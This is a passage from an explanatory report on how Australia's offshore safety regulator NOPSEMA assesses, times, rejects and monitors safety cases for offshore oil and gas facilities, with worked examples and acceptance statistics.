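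The assessor might also ask about a mooring failure in a cyclone. They would ask what size of wave the designers had allowed for, how many mooring lines could break before the plant drifted far enough to tear the riser, and whether the seabed valves would still close if the control cable broke before the riser did. Section 2.19 requires adequate provision for ballast control in an emergency, so the assessor would also ask whether the crew could keep the hull level after losing main power.

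Because this plant can disconnect from its riser, someone has to decide when to do so, and assessors must examine its command structure whatever other topics they choose. They work with the Australian Maritime Safety Authority where appropriate. The operator has to show who is in charge while the plant is connected, during a planned or unplanned disconnection, and on a voyage. Once disconnected, the plant is in effect a ship, and the manager who ran gas production may not be qualified to command it. The assessors check the arrangements against international rules on seafarers' training and safe crewing.

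The last topic is evacuation, which applies to both accidents. Under section 2.16 the operator must evaluate life rafts for the largest number of people likely to be on board. The assessor would ask whether that number included the extra workers who come for major maintenance. The assessor would also ask whether the crew could launch the boats on the high side if the plant were leaning, and whether the plan for a cyclone relies on helicopters that couldn't fly in one.

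Choosing to examine evacuation also lets the assessor check whether different parts of the safety case are consistent. For example, the fire analysis might predict a two-hour fire while the evacuation analysis describes a refuge that protects people for only one hour. The assessor can spot this contradiction without knowing which figure is right.

### What the independent validator adds

For some of these questions, NOPSEMA relies on a validation, which is a written statement by an independent expert or company about a facility's design, construction and installation. *The Offshore Safety Regulations* (Baker, 2014), a presentation on the validation work of the ship classification company Lloyd's Register, lists floating gas plants, fixed platforms, export pipelines and drilling vessels among the things to be validated.

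The law allows NOPSEMA to require a validation for a proposed facility or a significant change to an existing one. Under its *Validation Policy* (2020), NOPSEMA always requires one in these cases. A five-yearly revision without a significant change does not need one. The policy predates the current regulations, but NOPSEMA still lists it alongside its 2025 policies.

The agreed scope lists the safety-critical systems that the validator will examine and the engineering standards that apply to each. The validator has to consider whether those standards are appropriate as well as whether the design meets them. For the floating gas plant, the validator might ask whether a standard written for storage tanks on land suits tanks in a moving hull. Equipment that will become safety-critical later belongs in the scope, even if it won't be used for that purpose during the stage in question.

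The operator chooses the validator but must satisfy NOPSEMA that everyone who did the work had the competence, ability and access to data to reach an independent opinion. NOPSEMA reviews both the selection process and its result. If NOPSEMA does not receive a satisfactory validation within 60 days after the assessment is otherwise complete, it will usually reject the safety case, although it may allow more time.

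Validation covers hardware, firmware and software but not the procedures people follow. NOPSEMA distinguishes it from verification, which generally means checking that equipment has been correctly installed and works in place. Validation can't depend on those checks, because the operator can't install new equipment until NOPSEMA has accepted a safety case that provides for the installation, and NOPSEMA can't accept that case without the validation. Operators can partly address this by submitting safety cases in stages, so that a validation of the installation is ready before NOPSEMA decides on the safety case for operation. Otherwise, the operator is responsible for explaining in the safety case how it will verify the equipment.

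Validation is also limited by the quality of the operator's formal safety assessment. For a new facility, the validator must confirm that the safety measures are consistent with that assessment, but if the operator missed a hazard, a design can be consistent and still lack a control for it. The validator must also establish that the measures will protect people, so a good validator might notice the gap, but only if it falls within the agreed scope.

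### Does anyone check the facts?

NOPSEMA tells its assessors to generally make "a fundamental assumption" that the operator's information is correct. The policy gives no reason, but it is probably that assessors work from documents, sometimes about a facility still in a shipyard. They couldn't measure every pressure and test every alarm within the 90 days allowed for a new case or the 30 allowed for a revision. The operator also remains responsible for safety whatever NOPSEMA decides.

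A safety case can be well argued and still be wrong. Suppose an operator states that a shut-down valve closes in 30 seconds, and that gas would escape at 20 kilograms a second until it did. The fire analysis then assumes a release of 600 kilograms, and the operator designs the fire walls and refuge for that amount. If the valve has become stiff and takes two minutes to close, the release is 2,400 kilograms. Every later step may still follow correctly from the one before, so an assessor who checks only the reasoning will miss the error. Montara was a similar failure, because PTTEP's written standards did not describe what its crew actually did.

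NOPSEMA has some protection against this. The assumption applies only "in general", and assessors may consider any relevant information that is current and correct, or ask the operator for more. If an inspector has watched the valve take two minutes to close, the lead assessor doesn't have to accept the figure of 30 seconds. The assumption is also NOPSEMA's policy, not law. Section 2.26 requires a safety case to be appropriate to the facility, which surely means the facility as it is, not just as the operator describes it.

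How much this helps depends on what NOPSEMA already knows. For a platform that has been operating for 15 years, it may have inspection reports, incident reports and several earlier versions of the safety case. For a drilling rig arriving from overseas with a new operator, it may have almost nothing. The table shows which checks are likely to catch different kinds of false statement.

| Statement in the safety case | What might expose an error before acceptance | What might expose it afterwards |
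|---|---|---|
| The design of a new valve is suitable | Independent validation, if the valve is in the agreed scope | Testing and inspection |
| An old valve still closes in 30 seconds | Earlier inspections, incident reports or the workforce | Testing and inspection |
| Crews follow the permit-to-work system | Earlier inspections of the same operator, or the workforce | Inspection |
| A major leak should happen once in 10,000 years | Questions about the data and method | Leak records, but only slowly |

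The reply to the objection is strongest for new equipment, where someone other than the operator has examined the design. It is weaker for old equipment that the operator isn't changing, which needs no new validation, and for how people behave, which validation never covers. Workforce consultation could fill part of that gap, but NOPSEMA learns about the consultation largely from the operator's own records, which may leave out workers who raised concerns and were ignored.

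Inspections after acceptance can test the widest range of claims, because inspectors can visit the facility and compare it with the safety case. NOPSEMA uses what it learns during an assessment to decide what to inspect later. But by then people are already working at the facility, and sometimes something has already gone wrong. In May 2025, the trade publication Energy News Bulletin reported that NOPSEMA had inspected Esso's Bream B platform after a spill, found problems, and issued Esso with an improvement notice.

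The objection is largely right about the acceptance decision, but less so about the regime as a whole. When NOPSEMA accepts a safety case, it judges that the operator's argument is good enough if the facility is as described. For a new design, an independent validator has checked part of that description. For much of the rest, NOPSEMA relies on the operator's honesty and competence until an inspector checks the facility.

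NOPSEMA could reduce this dependence without changing the law. For each topic they sample, assessors could ask for the original records behind the two or three facts on which the argument most depends. Section 2.14 already requires the operator to demonstrate that its emergency equipment is fit for use, so asking for the valve's last few test results would be well within NOPSEMA's powers. The operator would still supply the evidence, but a series of dated test results is harder to get wrong by accident than a single figure in a summary.

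## How long does NOPSEMA have, and what may it ask for?

NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one. During that time, it may ask the operator in writing for more information about anything that belongs in a safety case. NOPSEMA can also meet either deadline by telling the operator that it needs more time, so a decision may take longer.

### What NOPSEMA must do by the deadline

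Both periods run from the day NOPSEMA receives the safety case, not the day an assessor starts reading it. If NOPSEMA returns a submission that fails the clerical pre-assessment, the period presumably restarts when the operator sends a corrected one.

Under section 2.27 of the Safety Regulations, NOPSEMA must, within the 90 days, either notify the operator of its decision, with reasons, or notify the operator that it can't decide in time and propose a timetable for considering the case. It may accept the case, reject it, accept it for some stages of the facility's life and reject it for the others, or accept it with conditions. The same options apply to a revised case under section 2.35, but the limit is 30 days.

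NOPSEMA has less time to assess a revision, probably because it usually involves less work. Assessors concentrate on what the operator is changing and don't normally reassess the rest. But five-yearly revisions also get only 30 days, even though assessors have to sample as many topics as they do for a new case, so the deadline is probably hardest to meet for those revisions.

The Regulations, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, set no maximum length for the proposed timetable. NOPSEMA could propose another two weeks or another six months, and it doesn't need the operator's agreement. The Regulations also don't require it to give reasons for the delay, although its own assessment policy does.

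### Requests for further information

NOPSEMA can formally request further written information, listing each matter it wants the operator to address. For example, it might ask where the data came from for an estimate of how often a joint will leak. It must give the operator at least 30 days to respond on a new safety case and at least 10 days on a revised one.

NOPSEMA may ask only about matters that the Regulations require in a safety case. This restricts it little, since a facility description has to cover "any other relevant matters", but it would probably rule out a question about whether the gas field is worth developing.

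If the operator provides everything NOPSEMA asks for on time, the answers become part of the safety case and NOPSEMA must take them into account. The operator should therefore be careful about what it promises. Suppose it replies that the crew will test a shut-down valve every three months, and NOPSEMA accepts the case. If the crew then tests the valve only once a year, it may be working contrary to the safety case, which is an offence.

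NOPSEMA may also ask the operator to put the answers into an updated version of the safety case. The operator must keep a copy where people at the facility can read it, so the update saves them from searching old correspondence to find out how often the valve is tested.

An operator that answers late, or only answers some of the questions, loses the right to have NOPSEMA consider the new material. NOPSEMA warns that it will then generally decide on the information it already has. It also strongly recommends that operators submit a table showing which part of the safety case meets each legal requirement, which should prevent requests for information the safety case already contains.

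### Why NOPSEMA limits its requests

The Regulations don't limit the number of requests, but NOPSEMA's policy normally allows two for a new case and one for a revision. Each request can contain many questions. Assessors may exceed the limit in exceptional circumstances, for example if the operator misunderstood a question or a minor clarification would probably settle the matter, but they must record their reasons.

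Under the policy, needing a third request for information on a new case is a sign that the operator can't provide it. If the case still isn't acceptable, NOPSEMA tells its assessors to reject it. More generally, if assessors can't decide to accept a case and nothing else explains why, they should treat that as evidence about the case's quality. NOPSEMA prefers rejecting a case within the legal period to asking more questions.

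This approach keeps the operator responsible for its own argument. An assessor who kept sending questions, each pointing to the next gap, would be helping to write the safety case. After Montara, NOPSA gave much the same reason for staying out of operators' planning meetings.

But an assessor may have trouble deciding for reasons unrelated to the operator's competence, such as technology that is new to everyone or a shortage of NOPSEMA staff who understand it. The policy allows for this by applying its inference only "in the absence of any other reasons". The rule's fairness in practice depends on whether assessors are willing to admit when the difficulty is their own.

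### Does the clock stop while the operator answers?

The time limit for assessing a safety case keeps running while NOPSEMA seeks further information, although no provision states this directly. The same Regulations explicitly pause the time limit for design notifications, under the heading "Time does not run while further information being sought", but the sections on safety cases have no equivalent. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) supports this reading, since it says that a request pauses the time limit for a design notification but mentions no pause for a safety case.

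The difference makes some sense. NOPSEMA needs the pause for a design because it has no power to propose a later date for its comments, whereas it can give itself more time with a safety case.

Requests for information can use up much of the standard period. Two 30-day requests take 60 of the 90 days, which leaves NOPSEMA 30 days to read the case, study both sets of answers and decide. For a revision, a 10-day request leaves 20 of the 30 days. An operator that already has the information can benefit from answering sooner.

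### Two timelines

In this invented example, NOPSEMA receives a new safety case for a drilling rig on 2 March 2027 and a revised case for a production platform on 1 June. It makes as many requests as its policy normally allows and sets the shortest period the law permits for each answer. Both operators answer on the last day.

| Step | New case | Revised case |
|---|---|---|
| NOPSEMA receives the case | 2 March | 1 June |
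| NOPSEMA sends its first request | 12 April (day 41) | 14 June (day 13) |
| Operator answers | 12 May (day 71) | 24 June (day 23) |
| NOPSEMA sends a second request and proposes a new timetable | 26 May (day 85) | None |
| Standard period ends | 31 May (day 90) | 1 July (day 30) |
| Operator answers the second request | 25 June (day 115) | None |
| NOPSEMA makes its first decision | 16 July (day 136) | 1 July (day 30) |

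The revision finishes on the last permitted day, after the assessors have had a week to consider the answers. The new case takes 46 days longer than the standard period, but NOPSEMA hasn't missed a deadline, because it proposed a new timetable on day 85.

NOPSEMA would have had to work much faster to fit both requests into 90 days. For example, it could have spent 14 days on the safety case before sending the first request, 7 days on the first set of answers and 9 days on the second. That might be enough time for a familiar rig, but it would be very little for a new floating gas plant.

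These dates lead only to a first decision. If the assessors are still not satisfied on 16 July, the operator gets a chance to change the case and resubmit it, which starts a new 90-day period.

NOPSEMA advises operators to submit new cases well before they plan to start work. At Montara-era costs of A$500,000 to A$1 million a day, a company that had hired the rig from 1 June but couldn't use it until 17 July would have spent A$23 million to A$46 million on an idle rig.

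### Late decisions and silence

If NOPSEMA misses the deadline without proposing a timetable, it breaches section 2.27 or 2.35, but its eventual decision is still valid. Nobody can use the delay to invalidate a rejection or an acceptance.

If NOPSEMA doesn't respond, the safety case is neither accepted nor rejected and remains undecided. Under section 1.5, a safety case is in force only if NOPSEMA has accepted it, so the operator of a new facility can't start the work until then.

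The operator of an existing facility is in a better position, because the accepted safety case stays in force and the facility can keep running while NOPSEMA considers the revision. This matters particularly for five-yearly revisions, which operators submit in the last 14 days of the five-year period. NOPSEMA then has 30 days, so its decision will often come after the five years are up.

A pending revision also has one limited effect under section 2.46. The section prohibits work when a significant new or increased risk has arisen, unless the operator has provided for that risk in the accepted case or in a submitted revision that NOPSEMA has not refused.

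For example, the gas reaching a platform might turn out to contain poisonous hydrogen sulphide when the accepted case assumed that it wouldn't. If the operator submits a revision with new detectors and breathing equipment, section 2.46 doesn't require it to stop production while NOPSEMA decides. This is the closest the Regulations come to treating NOPSEMA's silence as permission, but the operator still can't begin an activity that the accepted case doesn't cover, or work in a way that contradicts it. It also keeps its general duty to protect the crew.

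Under these rules, the company that wants to start something new bears most of the burden of delay. This gives NOPSEMA some protection against commercial pressure, since an operator can't get permission just because an overworked assessor misses a deadline. But the deadline also does little to force a decision, and an operator that has waited for months has no automatic remedy under the safety case rules.

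### One revision at a time

NOPSEMA won't assess two submissions for the same safety case at once. If an operator sends a revision while NOPSEMA is still considering an earlier submission, it notifies the operator that it can't yet decide on the later one.

The policy doesn't explain why, but there is a practical reason. Suppose an operator submits a revision to install a new compressor and, two weeks later, another to change the platform's emergency procedures. If the new procedures assume the compressor is there, NOPSEMA can't sensibly judge them until it has decided whether to accept the first revision.

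The rule gives operators a reason to plan their changes together, but it could be awkward if an operator needed to make an urgent safety improvement while NOPSEMA was still assessing a routine revision. The operator might be able to withdraw the earlier submission, since NOPSEMA's statistics include a category for "recalled" or cancelled assessments. The operator could also ask NOPSEMA to consent to a departure from the accepted safety case.

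Under its policy, NOPSEMA proposes a timetable for the later revision "if possible", but section 2.35 of the Regulations requires one whenever NOPSEMA reports that it can't decide in time. NOPSEMA may not know when the first assessment will finish, but it could still propose to decide on the revision within, say, 30 days of finishing that assessment.

### When the validation is missing

NOPSEMA has published two apparently conflicting rules about late validations from the independent expert. On its website, NOPSEMA tells operators that it can accept a safety case only if it receives the validation before the assessment period ends. But under its assessment policy, NOPSEMA ordinarily waits 60 days after the assessors have finished before rejecting a case for lack of a validation.

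The rule on the web page still seems to be current, although the page refers to the 2009 Regulations. NOPSEMA's advice on the safety case lifecycle, which it updated in December 2025, contains much the same rule, and the policy dates from July 2025.

The two rules can both be right, because the website explains what an operator must do to have a safety case accepted within the period, while the policy covers how long NOPSEMA will wait before it rejects the case. The Regulations set no deadline for the validation, so NOPSEMA is free to choose one.

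In the rig example, suppose the assessors finish everything else on 21 May and the validation is still missing. NOPSEMA can't accept the case, so by 31 May it would have to notify the operator that it can't decide, and propose a new timetable. It would then ordinarily reject the case if a satisfactory validation hadn't arrived by 20 July, unless the operator had a good reason for needing longer. The 60 days are a grace period, and relying on them could delay the start of work.

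### What "99 per cent on time" measures

In 2024–25 NOPSEMA issued 112 safety case notifications, 14 for new cases and 98 for revisions. It reported that 99 per cent were on time, which means that only one was late. NOPSEMA attributed late notices across safety cases, well plans and environment plans to "varying extenuating circumstances" that it had discussed with the companies when they submitted their documents.

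The record is good, but it is based on when NOPSEMA first formally notified the operator in writing, which may be before it made a decision. Under the Regulations, a notice proposing a new timetable meets the deadline just as a decision does. The new case in the timeline above would therefore count as on time on day 85, and its first decision on day 136 wouldn't affect the figure. A revision that NOPSEMA had queued behind another could also count as on time before anyone had assessed it.

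A request for further information doesn't meet the legal deadline, because it is not one of the notices listed in section 2.27 or 2.35. NOPSEMA might still count a request as the first notification in its statistics, because its definition, an assessment where it has "formally notified the duty holder in writing", could cover one. If so, NOPSEMA could send a request on day 40 of a new case and nothing more until day 120, miss the legal deadline, and still record the case as on time.

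NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Data Tables* show that the first notification and the final decision are often separate events. Between January and March 2025, NOPSEMA sent a first notification on 29 safety cases, 97 per cent of them on time, and completed 35 assessments. A final decision is itself a written notice, so if it were always the first notice, NOPSEMA couldn't have completed assessments of more cases than it notified. In at least six of the 35 assessments, the operator must have received the first notice before January, unless NOPSEMA closes its files some time after giving its decision.

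A reasonable argument for counting first notifications is that the time to a final decision depends partly on how quickly and how well the operator answers questions, which NOPSEMA doesn't control. But the figure is of little help to a company deciding when to hire a rig, or to anyone who wants to know whether the assessors are keeping up. NOPSEMA already records when each case arrives and when it completes the assessment, so it could publish the typical number of days between the two and how many of those days it spent waiting for the operator.

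## What happens when a safety case is not good enough?

If a safety case is not good enough, NOPSEMA must give the operator a chance to revise and resubmit it. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA must reject it, but the operator can start again with a new submission. The consequences of failing depend mostly on whether the facility already has an accepted safety case. If it does, it can usually carry on as before, but otherwise it can't start work.

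From 2021 to 2025, NOPSEMA completed 458 safety case assessments and accepted 379 safety cases, or about 83 per cent. The other 17 per cent were not necessarily final refusals.

### Two attempts, then a fresh start

The process starts when NOPSEMA proposes to reject a safety case because it is not satisfied that the case meets all the legal criteria. The operator may have been unable to fill gaps in the case after two requests for information, or NOPSEMA may never have received the independent validation.

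Under section 2.26 of the Safety Regulations, NOPSEMA must then give the operator "a reasonable opportunity" to change the case and resubmit it. The operator decides what to change. The Regulations don't define "reasonable", but NOPSEMA treats it as 180 days or fewer. For example, it could allow two weeks for a missing set of test results and the full 180 days for a new fire analysis. If the operator doesn't resubmit in time, NOPSEMA rejects the case.

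NOPSEMA has a new period of 90 days to assess a resubmitted case, or 30 days if it is a revision. It applies the same criteria again and must reject the case if any criterion is still not met to its satisfaction. It has no duty to offer a third attempt. But the Regulations do not stop the operator from making a new submission the next day, and a new submission seems to bring the same right to a second attempt.

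| Step | New case | Revised case |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 90 days | 30 days |
| Operator changes the case | Up to 180 days | Up to 180 days |
| Second assessment | 90 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **360 days** | **240 days** |

These totals are the longest that both attempts would ordinarily take. Half of the 360 days are for the operator to use, so an operator that fixed its case in three weeks would have a final answer in about 200 days, even if NOPSEMA used all its own time.

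The process can also take longer than 360 days. That total excludes any extra time NOPSEMA gives itself in either assessment by proposing a new timetable, and the 60 days it will ordinarily wait for a late validation. It also excludes work before submission, such as agreeing on the scope of the validation, and any fresh start after the second failure. In the earlier example of a drilling rig, NOPSEMA made its first decision on 16 July 2027, after 136 days. If that decision were negative and the operator took the full 180 days, it would resubmit on 12 January 2028. NOPSEMA would then have until 11 April, 406 days after the original submission.

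The Regulations distinguish between proposing to reject a case and rejecting it, but NOPSEMA uses the terms less carefully. According to *OPGGS Regulations*, an advice page on its website, NOPSEMA may notify the operator of a rejection if the first submission is unacceptable. Its assessment policy also discusses resubmission "following any rejection". So when a company reports that NOPSEMA has rejected its safety case, the company may have failed only the first attempt.

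### New facilities wait, existing ones carry on

If NOPSEMA rejects the safety case for a new facility, the operator is still prohibited from starting work. An operator that has already towed a floating gas plant to the field and hired the crew has to pay for both while it revises the case. It may be able to do some of the work if NOPSEMA has accepted the case for an earlier stage, such as installation.

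If NOPSEMA rejects a revised safety case for an existing facility, section 2.36 keeps the old one in force as if the operator had never submitted the revision. For example, if the revision was to add a compressor to a gas platform, the operator can't install the compressor but can keep producing gas with its existing equipment.

Keeping the existing safety case in force after a revision is rejected is sensible when the old arrangements are still safe, but an operator may have to revise its case because they are not. Under section 2.30, for example, it must submit a revision if the technical knowledge behind the case has become outdated or the risk to people has increased significantly. If NOPSEMA rejects such a revision, the safety case that remains in force no longer fits the facility.

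Section 2.46 deals with part of this problem. It lets the operator keep working only until NOPSEMA refuses the revision, as in the earlier hydrogen sulphide example. The affected work must then stop unless the old safety case provides for the risk.

It is less clear which refusal ends this protection. If only a final rejection counts, the operator could keep working for up to 210 days after NOPSEMA first finds the revision inadequate, with 180 days to change it and 30 for the second assessment. If the first negative decision counts, the operator has to stop work while it improves the revision. The second reading is safer, but the first fits better with the Regulations' distinction between proposing to reject and rejecting.

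NOPSEMA can limit the risk to people while the operator revises its safety case. It can set a much shorter period for resubmission, and its inspectors can order dangerous work to stop. In 2025, it issued a prohibition notice to suspend drilling because well control equipment did not meet the standard in the facility's safety case, according to NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*.

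After NOPSEMA makes a final decision to reject a revision, its policy is that it must also consider whether to withdraw its acceptance of the old safety case. From 2016 to 2025, it gave notice only three times that it intended to withdraw an acceptance. It can instead take the less drastic step of asking for another revision. Assessors who examine a proposed change in detail may find that the weakness was already in the old safety case, and NOPSEMA can then require the operator to fix it.

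### Why NOPSEMA avoids conditional acceptance

The Regulations also allow NOPSEMA to accept a safety case with conditions or limitations. Breaching one carries the same penalties as working contrary to the safety case. NOPSEMA imposes them only in exceptional circumstances and with its chief executive's agreement. If assessors can't accept a case without conditions, and nothing else explains why, they should treat that as a sign of a poor case and prefer to reject it.

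Suppose the evacuation analysis for the floating gas plant provides enough life rafts for 100 people, but 120 live on board. NOPSEMA could accept the case on condition that no more than 100 people stay there. That would deal with the shortage, but NOPSEMA would have solved the problem for the operator. Assessors also examine only a sample of each safety case, so a serious mistake in the sample makes mistakes elsewhere more likely. If NOPSEMA rejects the case, the operator has a reason to check the rest of it instead of fixing only the mistake the assessors found.

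Another kind of condition would let the operator start work and finish its analysis later. The crew would then face the hazard before anyone had shown that the controls were adequate. NOPSEMA would also have to check that the operator completed the analysis, when stopping work would be much more expensive.

The legal test leaves little room for conditions, because a safety case has to meet every criterion and a condition can't replace an analysis that the operator has left out. A condition makes most sense when the case is sound within certain limits, for example when a rig's case is adequate for the calm season but weak on cyclones.

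A condition confining that rig to the calm season would let it work safely straight away. But the operator can propose the same limit itself, either when it answers a request for information or when it resubmits the case. The limit then becomes part of the safety case and is just as binding as a condition. For new cases, the policy against conditions therefore mainly causes delay, and it makes the operator responsible for working out the safe limits.

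The policy is harder to defend for revisions. Suppose an operator wants to replace a platform's ageing fire pumps, but the same revision contains a badly written maintenance programme. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the platform keeps the old pumps. The crew may then be worse off than if NOPSEMA had accepted the revision and required the operator to keep its existing maintenance programme. The operator could resubmit with only the pumps, but that would still delay their replacement. An exception approved by the chief executive would be easiest to justify in a case like this.

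Having to either accept or reject a safety case could also put pressure on assessors. When a rejection might leave an expensive rig idle, an assessor with a modest doubt could be tempted to accept the case, whereas being able to attach a condition would let them act on the doubt. The duty to offer a second attempt relieves some of this pressure, since a first rejection does not end the project.

### The Compliance Committee and the briefing

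Under its general assessment policy, NOPSEMA has its teams refer "significant" decisions, including some rejections, to its Compliance Committee. The policy's examples are repeated rejections and rejections that could disrupt a project's schedule enough to attract the attention of the media or a minister.

A second opinion could catch an unreasonable rejection and support an assessor who has to refuse a large company. But all the listed examples are refusals. Wrongly accepting a weak case causes no delay and draws no press attention, though it is the mistake that could kill people. Because these are only examples, a team could presumably refer a doubtful acceptance too, and directors already review assessment findings for consistency. NOPSEMA could still make the use of second opinions more balanced by adding borderline acceptances to the list.

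NOPSEMA also offers the operator a meeting after a rejection to explain its findings and the reasons for its decision. It supports in writing anything it says there. The formal notice must include reasons anyway, but the meeting lets the operator ask what NOPSEMA found unconvincing, so it doesn't spend months revising the wrong parts of the safety case.

### Can an operator challenge the decision?

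An operator that thinks NOPSEMA is wrong has few options besides trying again. The Safety Regulations provide no appeal to a body that could assess the safety case afresh. The operator can seek judicial review in the Federal Court, but the court decides only whether NOPSEMA made its decision lawfully, not whether the safety case is good enough.

A challenger can first ask for a formal statement of reasons, following the procedure in NOPSEMA's *Statements of Reasons under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (2020). The applicant must be a "person aggrieved" by the decision, which would surely include an operator whose safety case NOPSEMA rejected. The request must come within 28 days of notice of the decision or, failing that, within a reasonable time. NOPSEMA then has up to 28 days to set out its findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for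 its decision. It may withhold certain confidential information, such as trade secrets, but the court can order it to produce documents.

The courts have overturned a NOPSEMA decision, but that decision was to accept an environment plan, not to reject a safety case. A traditional owner from the Tiwi Islands challenged NOPSEMA's acceptance of the energy company Santos's plan to drill wells for its Barossa gas project. According to JWS's *Barossa project paused due to federal court*, a law firm's note on the case, the judge found that NOPSEMA had not been lawfully satisfied that Santos had consulted everyone it was required to. The judge did not decide whether Santos had failed to do so. The Federal Court of Australia upheld the ruling on appeal, finding that NOPSEMA's decision-maker had misunderstood the law on whom Santos had to consult.

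A later Federal Court of Australia challenge to the environment plan for Santos's Reindeer project also rested on an alleged misreading of the law. The challenger argued that NOPSEMA should have required a financial assurance covering the cost of decommissioning.

NOPSEMA's acceptance of a safety case could be open to a similar challenge. For example, a court could presumably set it aside if NOPSEMA misunderstood which workers the operator had to consult. A challenge arguing that the living quarters are too close to the compressor would be much harder to bring, because it concerns engineering judgement.

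If an operator won in court, the court would usually send the decision back to NOPSEMA to make again rather than accept the safety case itself. Most operators would probably find it quicker to fix the safety case and resubmit it.

### How often does NOPSEMA say no?

NOPSEMA publishes annual tables of the safety case assessments it has completed, but doesn't say how many were acceptances and how many were rejections. Its 2025 industry report gives the number of acceptances. The table below shows both sets of figures.

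| Year | Completed assessments | Acceptances | Acceptances as a share of completed assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 56 | 84% |
| 2022 | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| 2023 | 114 | 95 | 83% |
| 2024 | 91 | 73 | 80% |
| 2025 | 108 | 93 | 86% |
| **Total** | **458** | **379** | **83%** |

The share has stayed between 79 and 86 per cent, although the number of acceptances has varied widely. NOPSEMA attributes the 2025 increase to drilling rigs coming to Australia to drill new wells and plug old ones. More acceptances in a year therefore mainly reflect more offshore activity, and don't mean that operators are writing better safety cases.

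Most of these decisions came before the current Regulations took effect in June 2025. That probably makes little difference, because the list of main changes in the Minister for Resources' *Explanatory Statement* (2024) does not include the procedure for rejecting a safety case.

The two sets of figures seem to match, although NOPSEMA doesn't explain how they relate. Acceptances rise and fall with completed assessments every year, but not with first notices to operators, which fell in 2023 while acceptances rose. NOPSEMA accepted 95 cases that year but sent first notices on only 93, so it can't be counting acceptances by the date of the first notice.

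Small mismatches are still possible because NOPSEMA might, for example, accept a case in December and close the file in January. It also breaks down acceptances by type of facility, so it may count a safety case that covers several facilities more than once. If so, the real share would be somewhat lower than 83 per cent.

The two totals differ by 79. How many of those 79 were final rejections depends largely on how NOPSEMA counts resubmissions. If it counts a resubmission as a second assessment, a case that was rejected once and then accepted would add two completed assessments but only one acceptance. All 79 could then be rejected first attempts whose resubmissions NOPSEMA accepted. If it counts both attempts as one assessment, most of the 79 were probably final rejections. Some could also be cases that NOPSEMA accepted for one stage and rejected for another, depending on how it classifies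 them. On these figures, the share of safety cases that NOPSEMA eventually accepts could be from about 83 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Operators don't seem to withdraw weak cases in large numbers to avoid rejection. From 2016 to 2025 they submitted 897 new and revised safety cases, and NOPSEMA completed 884 assessments, a count that excludes withdrawn cases and those still in progress. If the 897 submissions include those cases, there can't have been many withdrawals.

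At least 18 of the 79 must have been revisions, because NOPSEMA completed only 61 assessments of new cases in those five years. The number is probably much higher. If new and revised cases failed at the same rate, about 11 of the 79 were new cases, or roughly two a year, and 68 were revisions. In most instances, then, the facility would have had an older safety case to fall back on.

Even with these uncertainties, the figures suggest that NOPSEMA doesn't simply approve whatever it receives, since about one assessment in six (17 per cent) fell short of acceptance. But a rejection rate can't show whether the assessors rejected the right cases. Strict assessors dealing with competent operators could produce the same rate as lenient assessors dealing with careless operators. To tell which was happening, an outsider would need to know why the cases failed.

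It is difficult for outsiders to find out whether NOPSEMA has rejected a particular safety case. NOPSEMA keeps submissions confidential unless the law requires or authorises disclosure or the company agrees, and it decides case by case whether to publish a statement of reasons. An outsider is therefore most likely to learn of a rejection if the operator announces it or someone obtains the documents under freedom of information law. By contrast, NOPSEMA publishes environment plans in full, along with all of its directions and enforcement notices.

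NOPSEMA could publish much more about rejections without revealing company secrets. Its industry report gives the outcome of all 13 offshore project proposals (early environmental assessments of whole projects) submitted since 2014: NOPSEMA accepted ten, companies withdrew two, and one is still under assessment. A similar count for safety cases, listing first and second attempts separately and giving the main reason for each rejection, would show how often operators fail and what they get wrong.

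## What keeps an accepted safety case true?

An accepted safety case stays true only if the operator runs the facility as the case describes and revises the case when the facility or its risks change. NOPSEMA's inspectors check whether the operator does both. NOPSEMA can also demand a revision, stop production or, in extreme cases, withdraw its acceptance.

These safeguards have a mixed record. Since 2019 NOPSEMA has ordered production to stop or remain shut down at three large floating facilities with accepted safety cases: the *Northern Endeavour*, Shell's Prelude and the *Montara Venture*.

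### Changes that require a revision

Section 2.30 of the Safety Regulations lists the changes that require an operator to submit a revised case "as soon as practicable". Most of the examples in the table come from NOPSEMA's advice to operators.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| The technical knowledge behind the case becomes outdated | Pipes across the industry leak more often than the case assumed |
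| The operator plans a modification that the case doesn't cover | New equipment to increase production |
| Several planned modifications together change the risk of major accidents significantly | A long list of small alterations |
| The operator plans a significant change to its safety management system | A reorganisation that affects critical controls |
| A pipeline carries a different mixture | Carbon dioxide in place of natural gas |
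| The activities at the facility change | Moving from installation to operation |
| The facility loses a control critical to safety, or the operator removes one | Permanently disabling an unreliable valve on the seabed |
| The risk to people increases significantly | Disease-carrying pests arrive at the location |

Smaller changes don't need NOPSEMA's acceptance. The operator handles them through its own "management of change" procedure, in which staff assess the risks before going ahead. Converting a little-used storeroom into a gym or replacing a fire pump with an identical one would usually count as a small change.

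The operator decides which changes are significant, and it can get this wrong without realising. NOPSEMA gives the example of a crane whose hoist motor failed while the crew was lowering a 50-tonne piece of equipment. The load dropped about a metre, and a part broke loose and killed one of the crew. A week earlier, someone had replaced the motor with one that looked very similar and fitted in the same place but was designed for a different purpose. Whoever fitted it presumably thought it was a like-for-like replacement, so a rule about significant changes would not have helped.

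### Critical controls and the five-year clock

The 2024 Regulations clarified the duty to revise a safety case when a facility loses a control. Since June 2025, the duty has applied to the loss of any control that the safety case identifies as critical to safety. It does not apply if the control is out of service for testing, the operator has stopped the related activity, or NOPSEMA agrees in writing that no revision is needed.

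The explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation also mentions an exception for temporary losses, but section 2.30 doesn't contain one. If a critical fire pump breaks down for two weeks, the operator may therefore have to stop the related work or get NOPSEMA's agreement to avoid a revision.

Operators evidently don't revise the safety case every time a critical control fails. They reported 209 such failures in 2025 but submitted only 96 revised cases for any reason, according to NOPSEMA's annual figures. Many of the failures probably involved damage that the crew soon repaired.

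The 2024 Regulations also changed the timing of five-yearly revisions. Under the 2009 rules, each accepted revision effectively restarted the five-year period. Suppose NOPSEMA accepts a platform's first safety case on 1 July 2026 and a revision for a new compressor on 1 July 2029. Under the old rules, the next periodic revision would have been due in 2034. Now the operator must submit one in the second half of June 2031, however many other revisions it has made.

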